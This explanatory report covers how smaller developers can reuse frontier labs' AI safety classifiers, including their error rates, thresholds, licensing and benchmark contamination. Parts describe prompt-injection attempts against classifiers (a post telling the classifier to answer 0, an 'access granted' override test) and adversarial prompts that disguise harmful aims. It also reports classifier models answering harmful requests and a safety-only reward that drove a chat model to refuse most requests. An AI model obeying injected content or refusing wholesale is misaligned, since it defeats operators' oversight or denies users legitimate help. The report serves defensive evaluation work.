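# Reusing frontier labs' safety classifiers: what smaller developers can copy, what they may copy, and what errors come with it

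## What a safety classifier does and what reusing one involves

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that decides whether content breaks a set of rules. The content may be a message to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, a post on a social network or an uploaded photograph. The rules may cover threats, self-harm, weapons, sexual images of children, or anything else an operator wants to keep out.

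Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), have built strong safety classifiers for their own products. Smaller developers, from startups and nonprofits to individuals hosting a forum, face many of the same harms but lack a frontier lab's safety staff, data and computing power. Many would rather reuse an existing classifier than build one, and the nonprofit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) exists largely to help them do so. Reuse takes several forms, which differ considerably in how much of the lab's work they preserve and in what the lab or the law allows.

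### What goes in, what comes out and where it sits

*ProGuard* (2025), a paper on a classifier for text and images, describes the general task. A safety classifier takes a user's query and, optionally, the AI model's response. It labels each "safe" or "unsafe" using a taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories, and names a category if either is unsafe. The two labels can differ. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe, but a refusal to provide them is safe. Some classifiers also accept whole conversations, which helps when no single message reveals the user's purpose.

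A safety classifier outputs a label or a score. Those that output labels usually have two, but Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has three (safe, controversial and unsafe), according to *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on Polish-language classifiers. Shieldstral, a small classifier from the French company Mistral, outputs a score. An operator asks it one yes-or-no question about a prompt, a response, a pair of the two or an image, and it returns the probability that the answer is yes (Ponak, *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*). The operator then chooses a threshold, and content that scores above it is flagged.

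A classifier can check what goes into a model, what comes out, or both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the safety documentation for an image generator, describes both checks. The first covers the text and images that go into the generator and blocks generation if it finds a violation. The second covers the finished picture before the user sees it. A forum or messaging app may have no AI model to guard, and its classifier checks posts as they arrive. Flagged posts are either removed automatically or sent to a human reviewer.

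Large operators chain classifiers together. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company uses small, fast classifiers to find biology and self-harm content that needs a closer look, and a slower model then reasons about it under a detailed taxonomy. In some launches, this reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing, a share few smaller developers would want to match.

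A safety classifier is separate from the safety behaviour inside a chat model, which refuses some requests because its training made refusal likely. Such a refusal is an ordinary answer, with no label to log or score to adjust, and it protects only that model's conversations. An operator can tune a classifier, replace it or put it in front of a different model. OpenAI uses both as layers of defence. An open-weight chat model is one whose trained parameters anyone who accepts the licence can download and run. A developer who downloads one gets the model's refusals but not the classifiers that the lab runs around its own service. Conversely, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* advises against using its open classifiers as the chat model that users talk to.

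### Counting the errors

When harmful messages are rare, a classifier with low error rates can still flag more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose a platform handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful. If its classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, it flags 4,500 harmful messages and 19,900 harmless ones each day.

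| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 4,500 out of 24,400, or about 18%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either of them is low. Here it is about 0.31.

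Precision is this low because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so the 2% of harmless messages wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of harmful messages caught. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifier would reach a precision of about 98% and an F1 of about 0.94 on a test set in which half the items are harmful. A test set with a larger share of harmful items than the borrower's own traffic therefore overstates the precision and F1 the borrower will get. The 0.5% rate is also a high estimate for a single category of harm. At 0.05%, only about 2% of the flags would be right.

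Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the correct label, hardly helps. It is 98% in the example, and a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.5%. (A copy's fidelity, how often it agrees with the classifier it copies, is a different quantity again, since the original may be wrong.)

A borrower therefore needs to know how common harm is on its own platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes one method, in which a platform samples the content that people saw on a given day, has a language model label the sample, and weights each violating item by its number of views. The result is the share of views, not of posts, that went to violating content. The labels need regular checks against human judgement because the labelling model, the content and the policy all change.

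A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more harmful messages. Suppose that in the example it cuts the false-positive rate to 0.2% and recall to 70%. The flags fall to 5,490 a day and about 64% of them are right, but 1,500 harmful messages now get through instead of 500. As *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, notes when defining precision, a classifier can score high on it by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. An operator therefore has to consider recall and the false-positive rate together when choosing a threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls this pair of rates at a fixed threshold the operating point. A classifier that triggers automatic bans can't accept many false flags for the sake of recall, though a first filter that feeds a second, more careful check can.

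Some classifiers produce scores that leave developers almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one in 99.8% of cases, and when the experiment held false positives to 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. The label-only guard's scores tracked its accuracy closely. A developer who reads only the headline F1 score would miss this difference.

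### Why smaller developers borrow

Training a classifier first requires labelled examples. In the traditional method, as OpenAI describes it, people curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a fixed policy, and the classifier infers the policy from them without seeing its text. Changing the policy therefore means retraining the classifier. Harmful examples are also harder to collect when they are rare. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 50 harmful ones.

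Staff are also scarce. According to Technology Coalition's *How to build child safety capability without starting from scratch*, many technology companies have no dedicated child-safety specialists, and child-safety work competes with product development and a small team's other tasks. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* says that commercial vendors charge more than smaller platforms can pay.

For some material, a startup cannot simply assemble its own training set, even if it has the money. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most of the world, and that viewing them in volume endangers the viewers' mental health. OpenAI could train a classifier on such images only through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit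 that receives reports of such abuse.

A better classifier can help a lot even when it finds no more abuse. OpenAI released that image classifier in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that it would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be right, and reviewers would have about half as many images to check.

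ROOST works in this gap. Four technology companies launched it in February 2025 (Engadget, *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*), and its partner companies supply money and technical expertise. François's *Launching ROOST* put the initial funding at $28 million. ROOST distributes Osprey, a rules engine that automates decisions, and Coop, a console in which human reviewers work through flagged content. Coop was a startup's commercial product until ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 and spent several months rebuilding it so that other organisations could run it themselves (ROOST, *Coop is now a Digital Public Good*, 2026). ROOST also runs the ROOST Model Community, which gathers safety models that anyone can download. At the launch, Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* stressed that ROOST makes tools and leaves the content rules to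 the platforms. That is still broadly true, although the Model Community now also collects written policies that its members choose to share. Because OpenAI helped found ROOST, ROOST's praise for OpenAI releases may not be impartial.

The messaging platform Kyodo is the kind of developer ROOST has in mind. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), which also serves as an advertisement for Coop, reports over 700 million messages in two years, an average of just under a million a day. Kyodo has six reviewers and runs Coop for $260 a month. In one week, the team reviewed roughly 5,600 cases. The classifier in the example above would give them 24,400 flags every day. For a team this size, the false-positive rate determines whether a classifier is usable, and 2% is far too high unless something else sorts the flags first. Kyodo also sent NCMEC 19 reports in under two weeks, about cases that ROOST believes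 would otherwise have gone undetected. If so, that is a real gain, but recall can't be calculated from it because nobody knows how many cases were missed.

### Five routes

A smaller developer can reuse a frontier lab's work in five ways. It can download an open classifier, one whose weights the lab has published, and run it on its own hardware. It can use distillation, having a frontier model judge many examples and training a small model to reproduce those judgements. It can use extraction, building a classifier from an open-weight model's internal states, often with a probe, a small add-on that may be a single linear layer. It can reuse a shared policy, the written rules with their definitions, exceptions and examples, by giving it to a model that applies any policy it is given, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Or it can call a hosted service, sending content to the lab's servers and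 getting a verdict back.

Some developers combine self-hosted software with hosted classifiers. Kyodo hosts Coop itself, but Coop sends content to OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted classifier. ROOST says that all of Kyodo's safety data stays within Kyodo's systems. This seems inconsistent with ROOST's own diagram of the arrangement, because content has to leave Kyodo's systems for a hosted classifier to check it.

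### Three tests of legitimacy

Whether a developer can legitimately reuse a classifier depends on three questions, and a good answer to one does not help with the others.

Whether a developer may reuse a classifier depends on the licence, the contract and the law. Models that are free to download still come with terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, with a separate usage policy. ROOST prefers models whose licences allow commercial use and don't restrict what happens to the outputs, because many safety teams work inside companies and have to report some of what they find. Providers of hosted tools can also choose their customers. OpenAI gives its child-abuse image classifier only to organisations that apply and are approved, and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that these organisations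 must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

Fitness means having evidence that the classifier works in the borrower's own setting, with its users, languages and rules. In 1996, a profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, in England, from signing up for the internet provider AOL because of four letters in the town's name. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) use this case as a warning in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. Modern failures are harder to spot. Ponak notes that a model may do well on a benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to agree with the test's rules, then fail when an operator's rules differ from that judgement. A copy can also repeat the original's systematic errors on particular kinds of content.

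Averages hide some errors. Rodriguez and colleagues report that OpenAI's image classifier correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged "Black" in its test set, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Some of them work for ROOST, so their praise for OpenAI's openness is not impartial, but the figures come from OpenAI and reflect poorly on it. Other makers of such classifiers publish nothing comparable, so a developer reusing one can't tell whether a rival product is better or worse.

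Anyone can do some testing. At ROOST's October 2026 workshop, *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026), the organisers asked participants to bring one section of their rules and three to five examples to run through several open models. That is enough to expose a disagreement about what a rule means, but far too little to estimate an error rate. At a false-positive rate of 2%, even a hundred harmless examples would produce only two false flags on average.

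Responsibility means answering for the classifier's errors, whether to a user who lost an account over a harmless joke or to the family of a child whose abuse nobody noticed. The labs place much of it on the developer who borrows the classifier. OpenAI leaves developers to decide whether and how to act on the verdicts of its open classifiers, and its *CSAM guidance* makes developers who build on its services responsible for ensuring that their users comply with the law. A small platform that borrows a classifier therefore still needs someone who can review flags, overrule them and hear appeals.

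## Open classifiers with fixed categories of harm

The most direct way to reuse a lab's work is to download a finished classifier. The makers of most open classifiers chose the categories of harm and trained the model to recognise them. Meta established this approach in December 2023 with Llama Guard, a version of its Llama 2 language model retrained to classify conversations. Alibaba, Google, IBM and NVIDIA have since released similar classifiers.

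### From a taxonomy to a threshold

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) starts with a taxonomy of six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. It also gives guidelines for what counts as a violation in each category. For example, if a user expresses an intent to self-harm, a response that doesn't link to health resources is a violation, even if it is sympathetic.

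To get labelled examples, the team took opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had gathered for research on harmlessness, and had an internal Llama model write responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, the staff who look for ways to make models misbehave, labelled each message and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. The categories were very uneven in size. Criminal planning had 3,915 prompts, while suicide and self-harm had 89, which leaves about 67 for training and 22 for testing, so the published score for self-harm rests on very few cases.

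Inan and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which means they trained it further on a narrow task. They trained it to answer each conversation with the word "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any violated categories. Many small companies could afford this training, which took 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs, but the labels are harder to get.

Before producing each token (a word or part of one), a language model computes a probability for every token it could produce. The score is the probability that the first token is "unsafe", and the developer sets the threshold for flagging. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* also describes this method for a later version.

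The simplest classifiers of this kind learn the rules only from labelled verdicts. Llama Guard differs slightly because its prompt also lists the categories with short descriptions, which a developer can edit. To train the model to use this list, Inan and colleagues randomly deleted categories from the training prompts and changed the label to "safe" when they deleted one that the conversation violated. This trained the model directly to ignore missing categories but gave it much less training in applying new or redefined ones, so removing a category is probably safer than adding or redefining one.

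Editing the category descriptions helps a little. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with a few examples added for each of OpenAI's categories. It scored 0.945 on test prompts labelled under Meta's rules, which it was trained on. OpenAI's hosted classifier also did better under the rules it was trained on, scoring 0.856 on OpenAI's data and 0.764 on Meta's.

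### Llama Guard's current version

Meta has since replaced the six categories with a standard taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. As of March 2026, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* called Llama Guard 4, from 2025, its latest safeguard model. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and classifies text and images together. Its 14 categories include defamation, privacy, intellectual property, elections, specialised advice and the abuse of code interpreters, the tools a chatbot uses to run programs.

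Meta built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, a chat model whose layers each contain one shared sub-network and sixteen specialised ones. Meta deleted the specialised sub-networks, leaving a model small enough for a single GPU, then trained this smaller model on the data from earlier Llama Guards plus new multilingual and multi-image examples.

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model's documentation, reports that on an in-house test of English responses, the classifier caught 69% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, for an F1 of 61%. Recall was 4 points higher than Llama Guard 3's, and the false-positive rate was 3 points lower. In seven other languages, recall was 43% and the false-positive rate 3%. On the million-message platform of the earlier example, the English rates would produce about 109,000 false flags daily, and only about 3% of all flags would be right. Ordinary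 traffic may be easier to classify than Meta's test, so a developer should measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic before relying on the classifier.

Meta warns that defamation, intellectual property and elections are categories that may require current facts. A classifier of this kind can't look up those facts, so it can't reliably tell whether a polling date is correct, for example.

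### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a permissive licence and comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). One version, like Llama Guard, reads a complete prompt or response and outputs a verdict and a category. For responses, it also indicates whether the chat model refused.

There are nine categories: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's rules). "Unethical acts" includes hate speech, insults, defamation and extremism. "Politically sensitive topics" covers only deliberate, demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or cause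 social harm.

What the model flags under that heading depends on its training labels, which may be broader or narrower than the definition. On the Qwen team's own Chinese test of political prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 88.6. The best rival scored 48.3, and the other six scored below 20. Since the same team wrote the rule and the test, the gap mainly shows that other classifiers don't enforce this rule. A developer who reuses the model outside China may not want to enforce it.

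The training set has over 1.19 million examples, 85 times as many as the first Llama Guard's, and language models generated much of it. They wrote prompts for each category, often in pairs with similar wording, such as a question about making a bomb and another about making a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to flag the word "make". Chat models rarely give harmful answers, so the team got those from models that had not yet had safety training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, which reached an F1 above 0.9 against a human-labelled sample.

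Qwen3Guard's middle level, "controversial", is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. Few examples had that label, so the team constructed more. It split the data in half and trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then classified the half it had not been trained on, and any item that received different labels became controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is inconsistent about which ratio produces the strict classifier, so anyone copying the method would have to check. The "controversial" label therefore often marks content near the classifier's own boundary between safe and unsafe, which people may not disagree about.

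A developer using the classifier chooses between a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has permissive rules, the 8-billion-parameter model scores an F1 of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter rules, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Loose mode is riskier outside the major languages. On a multilingual test of harmful prompts, the average F1 across 30 less common languages is 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode.

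This switch raises the headline scores. The reported average of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but a developer reusing the model has to pick a mode before knowing which will do better. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an open rival with 7 billion parameters. On English responses, however, strict mode alone averages 83.6, compared with 79.9 for the best rival. The 0.6-billion-parameter model comes within two points of the largest on both reported averages, which matters to a developer with little hardware.

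*RealGuard* (2026), from a different team, found nearly the same scores for Qwen3Guard on public response benchmarks. It also found that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 82% of harmful responses, compared with 53% for Llama Guard 4.

The second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, classifies a response while the chat model is still generating it. It adds small classification layers to the end of a Qwen3 model. One set classifies the user's prompt, and another classifies the response after every token.

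Training the classifier required knowing where each harmful response became harmful. The team cut responses off at successive tokens and had several models continue from each point. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the team flagged the text up to that point as possibly harmful. Another model then judged that text without its continuations, because harmless text can easily have harmful continuations. The team treated the first token where the text failed both tests as the start of the harm, and gave every later token that token's label.

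Stream Qwen3Guard flags a response only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which prevents false alarms from a single token. It scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads complete text. In a test of 813 responses, its first flag fell in the sentence human reviewers had marked almost 86% of the time. For responses that included the model's written reasoning, it detected the harm within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. A developer could instead repeatedly resubmit the growing text to the complete-text version, but the computation required rises steeply as the response lengthens.

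### Google, IBM and NVIDIA

Google's ShieldGemma, from 2024, is built on its Gemma 2 models and comes in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *TRACE* reports that ShieldGemma was trained on 10,500 examples, far fewer than Qwen3Guard. IBM's Granite Guardian includes version 3.2, with 5 billion parameters, and version 3.3, with 8 billion.

NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter classifier that NVIDIA made by fine-tuning a small part of Meta's Llama 3.1. The benchmark *TRACE* reports that the classifier was trained on 514,617 examples and lists it as accepting user-defined categories. It lists Llama Guard as not accepting them, although Meta invites developers to edit Llama Guard's category descriptions. Both positions are defensible because Llama Guard's prompt can include new categories, but Meta trained it mainly on its own categories.

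### How scores fall on unfamiliar prompts

Benchmark contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, so the model's score partly measures memorization. This is a particular concern for safety classifiers because few harmful prompts are public, and developers use the same collections for both training and testing.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts placed a harmful aim in a plausible setting, such as business or research. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Young also reports large drops for most of the other classifiers.

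These accuracies are not quite comparable. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, which most classifiers easily recognized as harmless, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful. Recall on the harmful prompts alone is the fairer comparison, and Young's totals are enough to estimate it. The estimates for the new prompts are ranges because the verdicts on the ten harmless ones are unknown.

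| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% | 43–50% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 18–26% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19–27% |

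The strongest classifiers do catch fewer harmful prompts in the new set than in the public one. Qwen3Guard went from catching nine in ten to about one in three. Llama Guard 3's apparent fall of 26 points, however, comes almost entirely from the harmless conversations in the public set, and it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. A small gap between public and new scores therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier is good, since one that misses most harmful prompts in both sets will also have a small gap.

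Young's new prompts are a weak basis for ranking the classifiers. There are only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way, and all are in English. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One example presented as hard to detect is a plain question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a classifier could reasonably judge safe. Young also accepts that the drops in performance don't prove contamination, because the new prompts also differ in style from the old ones.

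Two other studies suggest how much the effect of contamination can vary. *GuardNet* (2026) tested protectai-v2, a small detector of attacks on language models. The detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, and zero on 200 prompts that the paper treats as unseen. Memorisation may not explain the whole difference, because the 200 prompts are ordinary harmful and harmless requests, and a detector trained on the wording of attacks might let them all through.

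*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. One category of a public attack benchmark had leaked into the classifier's training data. Recall was 80.6% on the full benchmark and 78.4% without that category, but the leaked category may also have been easier, which would explain some of the difference. Outsiders can rarely run this check on classifiers like Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard, whose training data is in-house. A developer that borrows such a classifier can best protect itself by testing it on a private set drawn from its own traffic.

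A change of format can hurt a classifier's performance as much as a change of wording. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on records of AI agents using tools and on cases that came with a written policy. The smallest Qwen3Guard did badly on unfamiliar formats, so they retrained it on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. Its F1 on the unfamiliar formats rose by 45 points on average, while its scores on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed.

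Every public classifier that Pham and colleagues tested also had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format, meaning its confidence scores were far from its actual accuracy. A developer who sets a threshold on chat messages therefore can't assume it will work on agent logs.

Young also found that NVIDIA's classifier and the smaller Granite Guardian answered harmful requests instead of classifying them in 13.6% and 11.1% of their outputs, respectively. Both are language models, so they can still write ordinary text. A developer should treat anything other than a valid verdict as a failed check and never show the classifier's raw output to users.

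### Violations prevented and harmless requests blocked

Benchmarks score a classifier by itself, but users care about how a chatbot behaves with the classifier attached. Meta measured this for Llama Guard 3 in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a study of cybersecurity risks. When the classifier checked both prompts and responses, the rate at which Llama 3 complied with requests for help with cybercrime fell by about half (50.4% for the 405-billion-parameter model and 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one).

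The share of legitimate requests blocked depended on where the filter was placed. On a set of borderline but legitimate requests, checking only the responses blocked 2%, while checking both prompts and responses blocked 10%. Meta's later documentation for Llama Guard 4 reports the same trade-off from internal tests: filtering prompts prevented more violations than filtering responses but caused more refusals. A response filter lets the chat model try to answer a suspicious question safely, whereas a prompt filter blocks the question before the model can answer. For a service whose users often ask about security, medicine or crime for good reasons, filtering only responses may be the better starting point. However, these are Meta's own results, and the 2024 figures cover only one kind of harm.

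Newer comparisons show the same tradeoff. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested classifiers on harmless requests that could be mistaken for harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 and 4 judged 94.8% and 93.2% of these correctly, better than Qwen3Guard or WildGuard, but they did worse on sets that mixed harmful and harmless content. A developer who chose by F1 alone would pick a classifier that blocks more legitimate users.

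A classifier can also help train the chat model itself. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward while training a small chat model. When the team rewarded only safety, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Many of those refusals were appropriate, because most of the test prompts were harmful. But when the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, 86.5% of answers were safe and only 5.3% were refusals, so the model was safely answering many requests that it would otherwise have refused.

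### When fixed categories fit a borrower's rules

Fixed categories let a classifier run on little compute, because the verdict is a word or two and a 0.6-billion-parameter model can produce it with a small fraction of the compute that a large model needs to reason about a policy. The behaviour can also be very steady. When Young reworded the instructions given to five classifiers in seven ways, the accuracy of Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model varied by only 1 point. The accuracy of the smallest ShieldGemma varied by almost 21 points, however, so a borrower should check how sensitive a classifier is to wording. The rules also stay the same between model updates, which makes it easier to compare one month's flags with the next.

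However, these classifiers apply rules that someone else wrote. Llama Guard 4's specialised-advice category covers responses with financial, medical or legal advice, and a legal-aid chatbot is built to give legal advice. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tests classifiers against the rules of particular fields, found that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 87.5% of the harmless items in one legal test set. ShieldGemma flagged none of them, but any classifier that flags very little will do well on harmless items. The test appears to have only a handful of items per category, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but a law firm would switch off a classifier with an error rate anywhere near that high.

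Some mismatches are easy to fix. A developer can ignore flags for a category that doesn't apply. A legal-aid service, for example, could drop the specialised advice category and keep the rest. A developer can also retrain the classifier on its own labelled examples. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard needed only 20% of another dataset's training examples to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of them. Retraining may therefore take fewer examples than starting with an ordinary model, but the developer still has to collect and label them.

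Fixed categories are harder to reuse when a developer wants to allow some of the content in a category and ban the rest. Qwen3Guard, for example, puts any sexual reference in the same category as descriptions of rape. A sexual-health forum that welcomes frank questions but bans descriptions of assault can't enforce that rule by dropping the category, which would let both through. Changing the threshold won't reliably separate them either, because the score reflects how likely the content is to break Alibaba's rule, and a frank question may break that rule as clearly as a description of assault does.

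## Classifiers that read a written policy, and policies shared as text

A developer like the sexual-health forum, whose rules don't fit fixed categories, can write them down as a policy and use a classifier that takes the policy as input along with the content. The classifier judges the content against that policy alone. The forum can change a rule by editing the text, without collecting new examples or retraining the model.

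OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of such classifiers with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in October 2025. Mistral AI, Zentropi and Musubi offer smaller ones. These models come without a policy, so a developer needs to supply one. Several labs and nonprofits publish texts that could serve as a starting point.

### Written reasoning or a single probability

A developer puts the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard in the system message, the part of a prompt that carries the operator's instructions, and the content to be classified in the user message. The model then writes out its reasoning about the policy and, separately, a verdict in the format the policy specifies. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), that format can be a bare 0 or 1, the code of the broken rule, or a label with a short rationale. The developer can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium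 or high; higher effort is slower but helps when several sections of a policy interact.

A reviewer can read the model's reasoning to see which rule it applied, which is useful when a user appeals, but the reasoning isn't a dependable record. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that it can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't reflect the developer's policy.

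The content can also contain instructions, such as a post that tells the classifier to answer 0. OpenAI trained the models to follow the system message over the user message, but they don't always do so. In one test, the system message forbade the model to write "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user message tried to make it write the phrase anyway. The 120b model passed 73% of the time and the 20b model 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the gpt-oss chat models from which OpenAI made them. The test used a chat setting, so the rates may differ when the models classify content. A forum whose users have reasons to evade its filter should still test some posts of this kind before launch.

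Shieldstral, Mistral's 3-billion-parameter classifier, doesn't write out any reasoning. Its prompt has three fields: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a yes-or-no question, and the text or image to check. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, explain how the model turns these into a score. It takes the numbers that it computes for "yes" and "no" as the next token, z_yes and z_no, and calculates

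s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If the two numbers are equal, s is 0.5, which is also the default threshold. If z_yes is higher by 2, s is about 0.88. The model runs on a single GPU with 16 GB of memory, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. It also accepts images, which gpt-oss-safeguard does not.

Writing out its reasoning can take a model far longer than producing a single probability. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) timed a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-35B, on policy questions about images. It took about 0.12 seconds per question without reasoning and 13 seconds with it, a delay that is acceptable in a review queue but too long for live chat.

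### How training teaches a model to follow the policy

OpenAI first built a classifier of this kind, Safety Reasoner, for its own use. OpenAI says training began with reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model labelled content under a policy and received a reward when its label matched the correct judgement of human experts. This made the reasoning that led to correct labels more likely. OpenAI can now change a live policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard an open-weight implementation of the same approach.

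Mistral's team relied instead on a very large set of about 54.1 million examples. About 45.2 million came from public text datasets, which used many different sets of categories. The team turned every label into the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the labels didn't need a common taxonomy. It also checked the original labels with a language model and dropped the examples where the model's answer didn't match the label.

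A model trained this way could still learn to answer "yes" to anything harmful, whatever the question. To prevent this, the team also paired each harmful text with questions about categories it did not violate, so the correct answer was "no". For example, a text that promotes violence would also appear with a question about a different kind of harm.

The public datasets rarely distinguish between closely related harms, so the team generated another 4.4 million examples that do. They gave a language model a harmless text, a target category and a "sibling" (a similar category from the same part of the taxonomy). The model rewrote the text so that it violated the target category but not the sibling, then wrote a question about each. Each rewritten text therefore appeared once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", so the classifier had to use the question to get both right.

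The team's test set reverses this arrangement by pairing one question with two texts. In one example, a harmless query about controlling gravity with the mind was turned into two texts, one about physical violence and one about kidnapping. The classifier had to say whether each text described deliberate physical harm. Both are harmful, but only the one about violence should get a "yes".

On a validation set with unfamiliar categories, a version of Shieldstral trained only on public text and image data had an F1 of 61.1 and missed more than half of the violations. Adding the rewritten pairs to the training data raised F1 to 84.4 and recall to 95.0%, but precision fell from 90.8% to 75.9%. The team then blended the weights of these two versions with a small share of a general chat model's, which raised precision to 92.0% and F1 to 88.7. A developer who copies this method therefore needs the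 blending step as well as the pairs.

On a separate test set, the finished Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a small loss for a model about one-seventh the size. The two tied at 84.9 on ordinary text benchmarks. However, ten of the twelve broad "unfamiliar" categories in the test had a loose counterpart in Shieldstral's training data, so the test mostly measures how well a classifier handles familiar harms that are defined differently.

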